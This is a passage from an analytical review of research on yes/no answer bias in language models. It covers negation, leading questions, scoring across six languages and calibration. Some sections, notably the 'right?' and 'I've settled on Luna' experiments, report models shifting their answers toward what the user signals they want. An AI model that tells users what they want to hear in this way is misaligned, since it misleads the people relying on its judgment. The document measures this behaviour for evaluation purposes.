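On this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes" in English and GPT-4o has almost no lean, nearly the opposite of Braun's conclusion. But the last column supports Braun's other finding, that the models share no tendency to agree. Gemma accepts more claims than it should, while Mistral and especially Llama-3.3-70B reject far too many.

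Much of the lean toward "yes" in English comes from the task about definitions, which supplies 39% of the texts. In that task the four models average between 68% and 78% "yes". Without it they would average between 54% and 60%, so the lean would shrink but not disappear. GPT-4o stays within three points of 50% on every English task.

Some models may also have overlooked the word "disagree". When Braun asked whether they disagreed that a sentence was defining a term, Mistral said "yes" for 97% of the real definitions and 67% of the other sentences. A model that understood the question would have said "yes" mainly for the other sentences. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma made the same mistake, as if the question had been whether the sentence was a definition. A model that does this gives the same answer to both wordings, so a readiness to accept the claim would show up as a preference for the word "yes".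 On most of the other tasks these models did say "yes" more often when the claim was false, as they should. (The appendix scores "yes" to "disagree" as if it meant A, so its accuracy figures for this wording need to be reversed. GPT-4o's 5% on soliciting customers is really 95%.)

Braun also tested only one prompt for each wording and generated each answer once, with random sampling. The Polish "disagree" question uses a verb closer to "deny", which may have contributed to the 81% for Llama-3.3-70B. Because "Yes" always came before "No" in the instructions, the models may have favoured the first option rather than the word "Yes".

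The experiment shows that wording strongly affects the answers. Braun used McNemar's test, which checks whether two sets of answers to the same items differ by more than chance. Nearly all the differences from the neutral wording were significant, but the test can't show which of the two wordings is biased.

### "No" in place of "I don't know"

The evidence that models lean toward "no" is stronger where researchers compare the models' answers with the correct ones. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* notes that a model may answer "no" to "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" because it has the sum wrong or because it favours the word. To separate these causes, the researchers also asked each question as a choice between two specific answers, so that a model could reject the claim without writing "no".

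For both formats, they subtracted the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no". On a balanced set, this equals the share of "no" answers minus the share of "yes" answers, which is the simple measure of yes-bias with its sign reversed.

The lean is strongest on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. On these, Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 0.83 in the yes/no format, which would mean answering "no" to over 90% of a balanced set, and 0.26 in the format where it chose between two answers. GPT-4o had 0.27 in the yes/no format and −0.16 in the two-answer format, so its lean changed direction with the format. Mistral-7B was an exception, with a smaller surplus in the yes/no format (0.06) than in the two-answer format (0.13).

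These models seem to use "no" partly to mean "I don't know". When "Unanswerable" was available as a third answer, Qwen switched to it on questions outside its knowledge for 94% of its "no" answers, compared with less than half of its "yes" answers. But it also gave up 60% of its correct "no" answers to questions within its knowledge.

Answering "no" when in doubt makes sense when most claims are false. For example, one question is whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. For a randomly chosen author and university, the answer would nearly always be "no".

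The study also reports that step-by-step reasoning makes the lean worse. It scores the lean as half the difference between a model's results in the yes/no format and in the two-answer format, so the score can rise because the two-answer results changed, much as in Braun's experiment. This happened with Qwen on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. With reasoning, its surplus of "no" answers in the yes/no format fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79, but its surplus in the two-answer format fell further, from 0.26 to −0.03. GPT-4o and Mistral provide better evidence because their surplus in the yes/no format itself rose, from 0.27 to 0.42 for GPT-4o and from 0.06 to 0.33 for Mistral.

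The lean also appears when the prompt contains the answer, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024) asked models to judge statements against a text. The statements came in pairs with the same information but opposite truth values. The models leaned toward "False" and were more overconfident when they gave that answer. Rewriting the text or the statement reduced the problem.

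### Attention to the word "No"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, looked for the source of the lean inside the models. Language models of this kind contain many attention heads, components that control how much the processing of one word draws on each earlier word. The prompts told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", so both words were there for the heads to draw on. For each head, the researchers calculated a score:

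score = Σ (a_Yes + a_No) × log(a_No / a_Yes)

Here a_Yes and a_No are the head's attention to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction, and the sum runs over the positions after the instruction. A head that gives 4% of its attention to "Yes" and 12% to "No" at some position adds 0.16 × log 3, or about 0.18. A head adds nothing at positions where it attends equally to both words or to neither.

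In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score summed over all heads correlated with the models' confidence in "no", with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.63. Yu and colleagues listed the 100 highest-scoring heads for each of three question types: general-knowledge, mathematical and logical. The lists shared between 74% and 80% of their heads. This suggests that some heads favour "No" whatever the question, although "No" was the later of the two words in the instruction, and a head that favours the later option would get the same score.

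To correct the lean, the researchers retrained these heads one at a time. They used questions that the model could answer in its own words but wrongly answered "no" to in the yes/no format. The correct answer was always "yes", so they used several stopping rules to keep the model from leaning toward "yes" instead.

With LLaMA3-8B, this worked well on general-knowledge questions from the StrategyQA dataset. The hit rate rose from 80% to 88%, and the published figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 12%. Misses and false alarms became equally common, and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.1% to 87.7%.

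On questions that asked whether a given answer to a maths problem was right, training raised the hit rate from 34% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 75%. The criterion moved from roughly +0.55 to −0.83, so a bias toward "no" became a larger bias toward "yes". Accuracy barely changed, from 54% to 55%. The model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones here, and training mainly changed which answer it gave when guessing, although Yu and colleagues present the smaller gap between precision and recall as an improvement.

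### Yes/no answers and ratings

A yes/no question also forces a model to turn a graded opinion into one of two answers. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models playing survey respondents with given backgrounds. The models judged 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", either by answering "Yes" or "No" or by giving a rating from 0 to 10. They supported the statements 74.5% of the time when rating them, with ratings above 5 counted as support, and 60.7% of the time when answering yes or no. People seem to do the reverse. In a survey of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in the binary format.

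The word "no" explains little of this drop, because most of it remained when the models answered with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The drop may also have a cause other than bias. A model that rates a statement 6 out of 10 is counted as supporting it, but might reasonably answer "no" when the only choices are "yes" and "no". The midpoint of the scale, which serves as the baseline for support, may not match the point at which a model's answer changes from "no" to "yes".

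In their other experiment, which used 213 news headlines, the models did lean toward the word "no". They called 24.6% of headlines positive when the two answers were the letters K and L, and 23.2% when the question was "is this headline positive?" When the question was "is this headline negative?", they said "no" 59.3% of the time, which under the instructions meant the headline was positive. The "yes" shares for these two opposite questions are 23.2% and 40.7%, which average 32%. By the same calculation that showed a lean toward "yes" in Braun's English data, this is a clear lean toward "no". Part of it may come from headlines that are neither positive nor negative, for which "no" is the natural answer to both questions.

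*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a newer study, also found a lean toward "no" when it asked models about stories in several languages. Its measure is equivalent to the average "yes" share minus one half. For plain questions, this averaged −0.11 and was negative for every combination of model and language. On the same scale, the value for the headlines is −0.18, and the values for Braun's English counts are between +0.10 and +0.15 for four models and −0.01 for GPT-4o.

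Differences between models are unlikely to explain the gap between Braun's data and the headlines, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were tested in both experiments. The way the researchers reversed the question may matter more. Braun replaced "agree" with "disagree", and a model that answers "yes" to the original but misses this change will also answer "yes" to the reversed version. Lu and colleagues replaced "positive" with "negative", which changes the property being asked about and is much harder to miss.

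## Negated and leading questions in English

In English, a yes/no question such as "Is it correct?" can be reversed as "Is it incorrect?" or "Is it not correct?", which literally mean the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, by Hasan, Greff and Grissom, compares the two kinds of negation in 29 models. The gap in accuracy was largest for Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, which was right 78% of the time when the negation was part of the adjective and 14% of the time when it was the word "not".

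### The competence floor

Every prompt in the benchmark gives one or two premises and asks about a conclusion. An inference is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, if someone must be at a party, they are probably there. It doesn't follow that someone who might be at a party is probably there, so that inference is invalid. Hasan and colleagues wrote 11 valid and 4 invalid templates and filled them with different names and activities. With all the wordings of the question, this gave 14,320 prompts.

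Negating the question reverses the correct answer. If the inference is valid, the answer is "yes" to "Is it true that…?" and "no" to "Is it false that…?". Pooled over all the models, accuracy was much more stable for the plain wordings than for the negated ones:

| Plain wording | Accuracy | Negated wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
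| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. Models that reason before answering might do better.

Overall accuracy can hide a strong lean. Qwen3-0.6B got 54.8% of the prompts right, which looks like slightly better than guessing. But it was right on 94% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and on less than 10% of those whose correct answer was "no". To expose this, Hasan and colleagues calculate the two accuracies separately, giving valid and invalid inferences equal weight:

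accuracy on "yes" = ½ (valid, plain + invalid, negated)

accuracy on "no" = ½ (valid, negated + invalid, plain)

The competence floor is the lower of two accuracies: the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". It is 0 for a model that always says "yes" and 0.5 for a coin flip. The lean is the accuracy on "yes" questions minus the accuracy on "no" questions.

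Of the nine models that beat chance, Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570.

However, a model can have a floor below 0.5 without guessing. GPT-5.4-mini's floor of 0.455 is slightly below Llama-3.1-8B's 0.469, although GPT-5.4-mini got 66% of the prompts right and Llama got 46%. GPT-5.4-mini's hit rate of 0.455 and false-alarm rate of 0.20 correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 and a criterion (c) of about +0.5, which means it can tell the cases apart to some extent but is biased toward answering "no". Because the floor combines sensitivity and response bias in one number, it is useful as a warning but unreliable for ranking models by sensitivity.

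### Which way the models lean

Fifteen of the models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". Qwen3-0.6B (+0.84) and DeepSeek-R1-14B (+0.82) leaned most strongly toward "yes", and Gemma 4 E2B (−0.66) and Granite 3.2 8B (−0.60) most strongly toward "no". Even within the Qwen 3 family, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B models leaned toward "yes" and the 4B, 14B and 32B models toward "no". Larger models tended to lean less in three of the four families with several sizes, but not in DeepSeek-R1.

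Negation didn't cause these leans. When Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor using only the plain questions, 10 of the 29 models had floors above 0.5, and the new floors correlated with the old ones at 0.90.

The stronger models' lean toward "no" is less certain, because the answer key treats a conclusion that doesn't follow as false. Given that Savir might be at the party, the key's answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be there?" is "yes". But the premise leaves open how likely he is to come, so a careful reader could answer "no" both when asked whether the conclusion is true and when asked whether it is false. Neutral headlines raised the same difficulty in the previous experiment.

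Gemma 4 31B's results fit this explanation. The model was almost always right when asked whether it was valid or invalid to conclude something, a question with a clear answer. With the other four negated wordings, it gave the expected "yes" for only about a fifth of the invalid inferences.

For valid inferences, the premises settle the answer. On these alone, Opus 4.7 has a lean of +0.13 instead of −0.25, Gemma 4 31B +0.22 instead of −0.20, and GPT-5.4-mini −0.04 instead of −0.34. So the sign of a strong model's lean can depend on which inferences are counted. The small models' leans toward "yes" are much harder to dismiss, since Qwen3-0.6B accepted 97% of the invalid conclusions even in the plain wordings.

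### Opposite adjectives against "not"

"Does it not follow that…?" had by far the lowest accuracy of the five negated wordings. To test whether "not" was responsible, Hasan and colleagues added "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?", which replace "incorrect" and "invalid" in existing questions with "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 33.6% with the new wordings, compared with 52.3% with the originals. The originals had higher accuracy for 25 of the 29 models, and the other four were all small models with differences of less than 5 points.

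Some of the most capable models had the largest gaps. Accuracy fell by 64 points for Gemma 4 12B, 61 for Sonnet 4.6, 57 for Opus 4.7 and 54 for Gemma 4 31B.

Hasan and colleagues attribute this to how people usually use such questions in conversation. "Is it not correct that he paid?" is often a rhetorical question from someone who thinks he paid and wants the listener to agree, whereas "Is it incorrect that he paid?" isn't used this way. They suggest that the models misinterpret the ambiguous "not", which makes them more likely to answer "yes".

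The published figures allow a closer look, because they include each model's share of "yes" answers as well as its accuracy. Since 11 of the 15 templates are valid, the two together determine how often a model said "yes" to each kind of inference:

| Share of "yes" answers | Gemma 4 12B: valid | Invalid | Sonnet 4.6: valid | Invalid | Opus 4.7: valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plain wordings | 97% | 27% | 99% | 35% | 89% | 13% |
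| "Incorrect" or "invalid" | 4% | 27% | 13% | 54% | 4% | 28% |
| "Not correct" or "not valid" | 92% | 30% | 96% | 54% | 81% | 26% |

The "not" row is much closer to the plain row than to the row for the opposite adjectives. These models mostly answered "Is it not correct that…?" as if it were "Is it correct that…?", which is how many English speakers would take it. Confusion would have brought accuracy to about 50%, and Gemma's 14% is far below that. Gemma seems to have understood the question consistently, but not in the way the answer key requires.

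A general readiness to agree would also have raised the share of "yes" answers for invalid conclusions. That share hardly rose for Gemma but did rise for Sonnet and Opus. However, "yes" is the expected answer for these conclusions if a model reads the question literally, so the rise could come from agreement or from reading some of the questions literally.

This explanation is incomplete. Hasan and colleagues use "Is it not probable that…?" as their example of a question that sounds like a request for agreement, yet accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as for "Is it incorrect that…?". They conclude that models have difficulty when "not" appears in the phrase that introduces the conclusion. Perhaps "not probable" is a more familiar way of saying "improbable", but the benchmark doesn't test this.

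### Adding "right?" to a question

A question can also encourage agreement without using negation. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. None of the choices has a correct answer, so any change in the replies when "right?" is added comes from the wording alone.

Each choice came in three wordings. One named only the option under test ("I'm deciding what to name my new cat. Is Luna the better choice?"). Another named both options before asking the same question, and the third asked "Should I go with Luna?". Each wording had a neutral version, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?". The models had to reply with only "Yes" or "No", and Parikh sampled four replies to each prompt.

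Parikh also asked about both options of every choice. A model that prefers Luna to Willow will agree more when asked about Luna and less when asked about Willow, so averaging the two cancels the preference. Subtracting the result for the neutral version from the result for the version with "right?" also cancels any constant bias toward "yes".

| Wording | "Yes", neutral | "Yes", with "right?" | "Yes", with "maybe?" | Effect of "right?" (points) | Models agreeing significantly less / more |
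|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option named | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 | 35 / 8 |
| Both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1.4 | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with…?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17.0 | 81 / 0 |

When the question names both options, the models look balanced. When it is "Should I go with Luna?", most seem to resist the suggestion, and none shifts significantly toward it. Parikh attributes the difference to the neutral questions. Models often said "no" to both cat names when asked whether each was better, apparently because they declined to rank them, but they could approve of either name as good enough.

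Adding "right?" can't raise agreement much when a model already says "yes" to most neutral questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo said "yes" to 91% of the neutral questions that named one option, so "right?" could raise its agreement by at most 9 points, and it rose by 4. When the questions named both options, it said "yes" to 56% of the neutral ones, and "right?" raised this to 85%. Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to only 2% of the neutral questions that named both options, so "right?" could lower its agreement by at most 2 points. With "Should I go with…?", its agreement fell from 59% to 8%.

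These limits can hide an effect but can't reverse its sign. The sign reverses because a change of wording shifts the neutral answers more than the answers to "right?". When a change of wording raised a model's neutral rate by 10 points, its agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6, so the measured effect of "right?" became about 4 points more negative. This relationship predicts that the effect would drop by 8.6 points between the wording with one option and "Should I go with…?", and it dropped by 9.9. The sign depends partly on the wording and partly on the model. Models that resisted "right?" most in one wording also tended to do so in the others, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.56 between the wording with one option and the other two.

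### Agreement or the word "yes"

In five of six model families, newer models agreed less than older ones with questions that used "right?", at least when the question named one option. The effect of "right?" on agreement went from +4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's models showed no such change. The trend did not appear with "Should I go with…?", which lowered agreement in old and new models alike.

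To check how much of this came from the word "yes" itself, Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant "yes". The increases in agreement mostly disappeared, with MythoMax going from +32 to +4, Phi-4 from +24 to +6 and Qwen-2.5-72B from +16 to 0. Much of the apparent readiness to agree was evidently a habit of writing "yes" that became stronger after "right?". But of the 49 models with a clear decrease in agreement, 48 still had one with letters.

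Whatever newer models have learned seems tied to the particular construction, so it is probably not a general habit of ignoring what a user wants to hear. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A model that discounted the user's preference should not have agreed more here either. "Maybe?" also drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, although part of that gap comes from a difference in meaning, since either cat's name might be the better choice.

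A "no" in this experiment can mean disagreement or a refusal to choose. Of 47 longer replies that began with "no", a human coder classified 24 as refusals or as "it depends". Agreement fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean that disagreement rose.

### Synonyms, antonyms and requests for agreement

*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of rewording yes/no questions: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with antonyms, adding an expression that seeks agreement, and adding a stronger expression of that kind. The tests covered open and commercial models, many of which said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Replacing words with antonyms reduced answer consistency the most.

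A model with a fixed preference for "Yes" or "No" would answer consistently when a question is reworded with a synonym but contradict itself when it is reworded with an antonym, because only the antonym reverses the correct answer. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of contradiction in models that grade other models' work, which answer "Yes" to both a statement and its negation. Consistency across synonyms is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

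Hasan and colleagues' results also show harm from antonyms. Opposite adjectives lowered accuracy by 13 to 19 points compared with the plain questions, though they did less harm than "not".

The rise in "yes" answers is harder to reconcile with Parikh's results, where adding "right?" usually lowered agreement. The difference may come from the models, since Parikh found increases mainly in older and open ones. It may also come from the questions, since a cat's name is a matter of taste, or from the expressions, since "right?" and "maybe?" had such different effects.

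Takayama and colleagues also found that some of these tendencies are present before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after rewording. It reached the same conclusion, and found that worked examples in the prompt reduced the inconsistency. Parikh's data on four open models partly support the finding that some of these tendencies precede post-training. "Right?" raised agreement by 9 points in the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, and by 16 after post-training. The other three base models showed no clear effect.

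### Wording a concept question

These experiments test inferences and choices more than knowledge of concepts. The questions include whether a conclusion follows from "probably" and whether Luna is a better name than Willow. A model may be harder to sway on a question about a concept, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, if it knows the answer well.

The closest evidence comes from legal interpretation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) uses nine variants of a question to test whether models judge that the ordinary meaning of a text covers a particular case. Negating a question that asked for agreement shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter base Llama model and by 46 points in the instruction-tuned version. Judging whether a word covers a case is much like judging whether a concept applies to a thing, so negation probably affects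 answers to concept questions too.

The safest default is a plain positive question, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" In Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, the five plain wordings were within 4 points of each other, while the negated ones spanned 29 points. If a check needs a reversed wording, "Is it false that an iguana basks in the sun?" is probably better than "Does an iguana not bask in the sun?", because a "yes" to the second could mean that it does or that it doesn't. Braun's "do you disagree" wording, which some models seem to have misread, carries a similar risk.

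Replacing a word with its antonym properly reverses a question only if one of the two words must apply. A trolley, for example, can be neither heavy nor light.

Small changes in wording can also change a question's meaning. "Is a brick a weapon?" and "Can a brick be a weapon?" resemble Parikh's "better choice" and "Should I go with…?" questions. The "can be" form makes a weaker claim, so a model can answer "yes" to it about many more things. If half the questions in a vector use "is" and the other half use "can be", the second half will contain more "yes" answers even from an unbiased model. It is better to use one form for the whole set and then repeat the set in another. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, recommends the same for moral questions, where a single wording can't separate a model's judgment from the effect of the frame.

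## What "yes" means after a negative question in six languages

A "yes" to "Do you not agree?" can mean "I do agree" or "Correct, I don't agree". Anyone who counts "yes" answers has to assume one of these meanings, and a wrong assumption can make a model look biased when it isn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, by Haonan Huang, Yuwei Lu and Chengkun Cai, measures how often this happens in eight models and six languages.

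### Two ways to answer a negative question

Linguists distinguish two systems for answering negative questions. In a polarity-based system, "yes" goes with a positive statement and "no" with a negative one, whatever the form of the question. If Johan doesn't drink coffee, a Swedish speaker asked "Does Johan not drink coffee?" would answer "nej" (no). In a truth-based system, "yes" confirms the statement in the question, including its negation, so a Japanese speaker would answer "hai" (yes). *The syntax of yes and no* (Holmberg, 2016) lists 44 languages that use the truth-based system and 49 that don't. In this sample, the truth-based system dominates in East Asia and is rare in Europe.

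*On truth and polarity in negation processing* (Vanek and Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment in which people read that a man had stolen a duck and then answered the question "Didn't he steal a duck?" English speakers mostly said "yes" and Mandarin speakers mostly said "no", although both groups meant that he had stolen it.

German and French have an extra word for contradicting a negative. A German speaker who answers "doch" to "Does Bill not smoke?" means that Bill does smoke, and French "si" works the same way. But German speakers still differ on whether "yes" or "no" is the better way to confirm a negative. In *Puzzling response particles* (Claus, Meijer and colleagues, 2017), German speakers rated replies that confirmed a negative statement, and most preferred "ja" (yes) while some preferred "nein" (no).

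Linguists usually class English as polarity-based, but the position of the negation matters. Goodhue and Wagner (2018), in *Intonation, yes and no*, point out that after "Is Jane not coming?" people can say "Yes, she is" or "Yes, she isn't". After "Isn't Jane coming?", "yes" can only mean that she is, at least in American English. According to Holmberg, some English speakers take a bare "yes" to the first question to mean that she isn't coming, while others don't accept it as an answer.

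In conversation, tone of voice often resolves the ambiguity. Goodhue and Wagner found that intonation affects how listeners interpret a bare "yes" or "no". *Is there a universal answering strategy for rejecting negative propositions?* (González-Fuente, Tubau and colleagues, 2015) reports that Catalan speakers use both words to confirm and to reject a negative, with different intonation. A model's written "yes" has no intonation, so readers can only use the rest of the sentence to tell what it means.

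### Reading each reply twice

Huang, Lu and Cai gave the models up to 105 short stories about someone's behaviour and asked for a moral judgment. The Korean and French versions used only 45 stories. Of the 105, 85 come from a published set with human ratings of how wrong each act is. The models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B, produced 1.1 million replies in total, and most ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

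One plain question was "Was what Finn did wrong?" The matching negative interrogative, which negates the main verb, was "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" Each question also had a reversed version that replaced "wrong" with "right", and other questions used pairs such as "agree" and "disagree". The models could answer with any sentence in some conditions, but had to start it with "yes" or "no" in others.

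The researchers classified the replies that started with "yes" or "no" in two ways. In one, they applied a fixed rule to the first word alone, counting "yes", "doch" and "si" as affirming the term in the question. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 read the whole sentence and recorded the judgment it expressed, ignoring the first word. If a model answers "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?" with "Yes, I do not agree", the reply counts as agreement under the fixed rule and as disagreement under Sonnet's reading.

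Both readings lead to the same two scores. Let q_p be the share of replies that judge the act wrong when the question contains "wrong", and q_np the share that judge it wrong when the question contains "right". Replies that don't take a side are left out of both. Then:

judgment: s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

keying bias: b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

"Keying" refers to which of the two terms the question contains. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 80% of the time. Both answers mean "wrong", so q_p is 0.60 and q_np is 0.80, which gives s = 0.70 and b = −0.10. The negative b means the model leans toward "no", because it judged the act wrong more often when that required answering "no".

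Suppose the same model answers "Wasn't it wrong?" and "Wasn't it right?" with the same judgments as before, but uses "yes" to confirm the negative. The 60% of replies to the first question that condemn the act now start with "No, it was wrong", which the fixed rule reads as "right". The rule therefore gives q_p = 0.40 and q_np = 0.20, so s falls to 0.30 and b rises to +0.10. The model appears to judge the act differently and to lean toward "yes" instead of "no". It writes "yes" more often than before, but only because "yes" now rejects the term in the question.

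### A different first word, the same judgment

With plain questions, b averaged −0.11 and was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language. Its size depended largely on the combination, so a figure measured in English may not hold for the same model in Korean.

The lean was larger for acceptable acts than for clear violations, perhaps because "no" can be the right answer to both wordings when an act is harmless, as it can be when a headline is neutral.

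After a plain question, the first word contradicted its own sentence in 3.3% of replies. After a negative interrogative, it did so in 31.3%. The sign of b also changed in 19 of the 48 combinations. The table shows b for each model, averaged over the six languages and calculated from the first word:

| Model | b, plain questions | b, negative interrogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
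| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| GPT-6 luna | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

GPT-6 luna would seem to lean toward "yes" if tested only with negative questions, and toward "no" if tested only with plain ones.

To check whether the judgments themselves had changed, Huang, Lu and Cai correlated the models' scores for all the stories after negative questions with their scores after plain ones. A correlation (r) of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the models could answer with any sentence, the median correlation was 0.94, so negating the question barely changed their judgments of the stories.

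Requiring the models to start with "yes" or "no" made little difference either. Their sentences after a negative interrogative again correlated at 0.94 with those written freely. But the first words correlated with the sentences they began at only 0.67, compared with 0.99 for plain questions. In some combinations this correlation was negative, so ranking the stories by first word partly reversed their ranking by sentence.

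A high correlation is fairly easy to get with these stories, because every model classifies the clear violations as wrong and the harmless acts as acceptable. A stricter comparison removes the judgments the models share and keeps only their differences. On this measure, free sentences after the two kinds of question still correlated at 0.66, but first words correlated at only 0.22. Correlations with human ratings of the stories had a similar gap. For free sentences, they averaged 0.63 after both kinds of question, but for first words the average fell from 0.60 after one kind to 0.25 after the other.

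### Can a model read the sentences reliably?

These results depend on Claude Sonnet 5 having interpreted the replies correctly, including its own. GPT-6 astra agreed with Sonnet 5 on 95.5% of the replies it checked, and Claude Fable 5 on 97.2%. Native readers agreed with Sonnet 5 on 95.5% of 400 replies in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and disagreed only about whether a reply took a side, not which side it took. In three of those four languages, the reader was one of the paper's authors. Nobody checked the Korean and French replies by hand.

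A further check focused on replies in which the first word and the sentence conflicted. Three Claude configurations, set to reason at length, confirmed the reading of the sentence in 93% to 96% of the conflicts after negative interrogatives, but in only about half of those after plain questions. The true contradiction rate is therefore probably closer to 2% for plain questions and still nearly 30% for negative ones. All three judges were Claude models and could share some of Sonnet's mistakes, but such mistakes would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

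### The wording matters as much as the language

Huang, Lu and Cai also calculated how often the models followed the polarity-based system, in which "yes" introduces a positive statement and "no" a negative one. A share of 1 means always, and a share of 0 means that they always followed the truth-based system. The table gives averages over the eight models for three kinds of question, with an English example of each:

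| Question | English | French | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.21 | – | 0.41 |
| "Do you not agree with it?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A rule that used one system for English and the other for Japanese would fail in both languages. Holmberg notes that Japanese speakers switch to polarity-based answers when the questioner expects a positive reply, as is usually the case with "Don't you think…?", so the high Japanese figure in the first row isn't a mistake by the models.

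The drop from 0.97 to 0.22 in English fits the distinction between "Isn't Jane coming?" and "Is Jane not coming?", but the position of "not" can't fully explain the drop. The last row also uses different verbs, and some of its questions contain a second negative idea, as in "Do you not disagree?" In the logic benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, several capable models answered "Is it not correct that…?" much like the plain question, even though "not" came after the subject.

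It was unclear what "yes" meant in response to one of Braun's wordings, "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" Based on the first row, it probably meant "valid" in English. That would fit the counts, since all five models answered "yes" to this wording more often than to "Do you agree…?"

The share also varied between models, from 0.01 to 0.50 for the English questions in the last row. When asked in Japanese "Do you not oppose what he did?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen tended to follow the polarity-based system, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral tended to follow the truth-based one.

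A share near 0.5 can also hide a bias toward a word. A model that starts every reply with "no" and then writes what it thinks will seem to follow one system when the sentence that follows is negative and the other when it is positive, but its "no" would not depend on its judgment. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from a habit of writing "no", and the overall figure of 31.3% doesn't separate these from misread answers.

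### Why calibration can't repair a misread "yes"

Calibration assumes that a higher logit for "yes" is evidence that the property applies. Suppose we ask "Does it not bask in the sun?" about an iguana and a trolley, and the model uses "yes" to confirm the negative. It might give "yes" a logit of −2 for the iguana ("No, it does") and +2 for the trolley ("Yes, it doesn't"). Subtracting a constant shifts both logits equally, so the trolley stays above the iguana wherever we put the cut-off. In a vector built from these answers, a 1 would mean the property is absent.

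Reversing the sign of every logit would solve the problem only if a model always answered this way. The shares in the table are often between 0.4 and 0.6, so any single rule would misread many of the answers. Averaging over reversed wordings doesn't help either. In the worked example, s combined the answers about "wrong" and "right" and still came out as 0.30 instead of 0.70.

Part of what looks like yes-bias or no-bias after a negative question is therefore an error in scoring. Other studies have found similar errors in ordinary multiple-choice tests. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer that instruction-tuned models wrote out. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) concludes that much of models'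 apparent sensitivity to paraphrasing comes from the scoring method, because the variation shrank when another model judged the replies, including those of older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

With negative questions, even the written first word of a reply can be misleading. Yes-bias experiments often tell the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", which removes the only part of the reply that would show what the word meant.

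The figures may not fully apply to concept questions, because the stories call for moral judgments, which have no answer key, and a model may answer differently when asked for a fact. In form, "Isn't this a tool?" is closest to "Wasn't it wrong?", so an English "yes" probably means it is a tool, while a Chinese "yes" to the equivalent question would more often mean it isn't.

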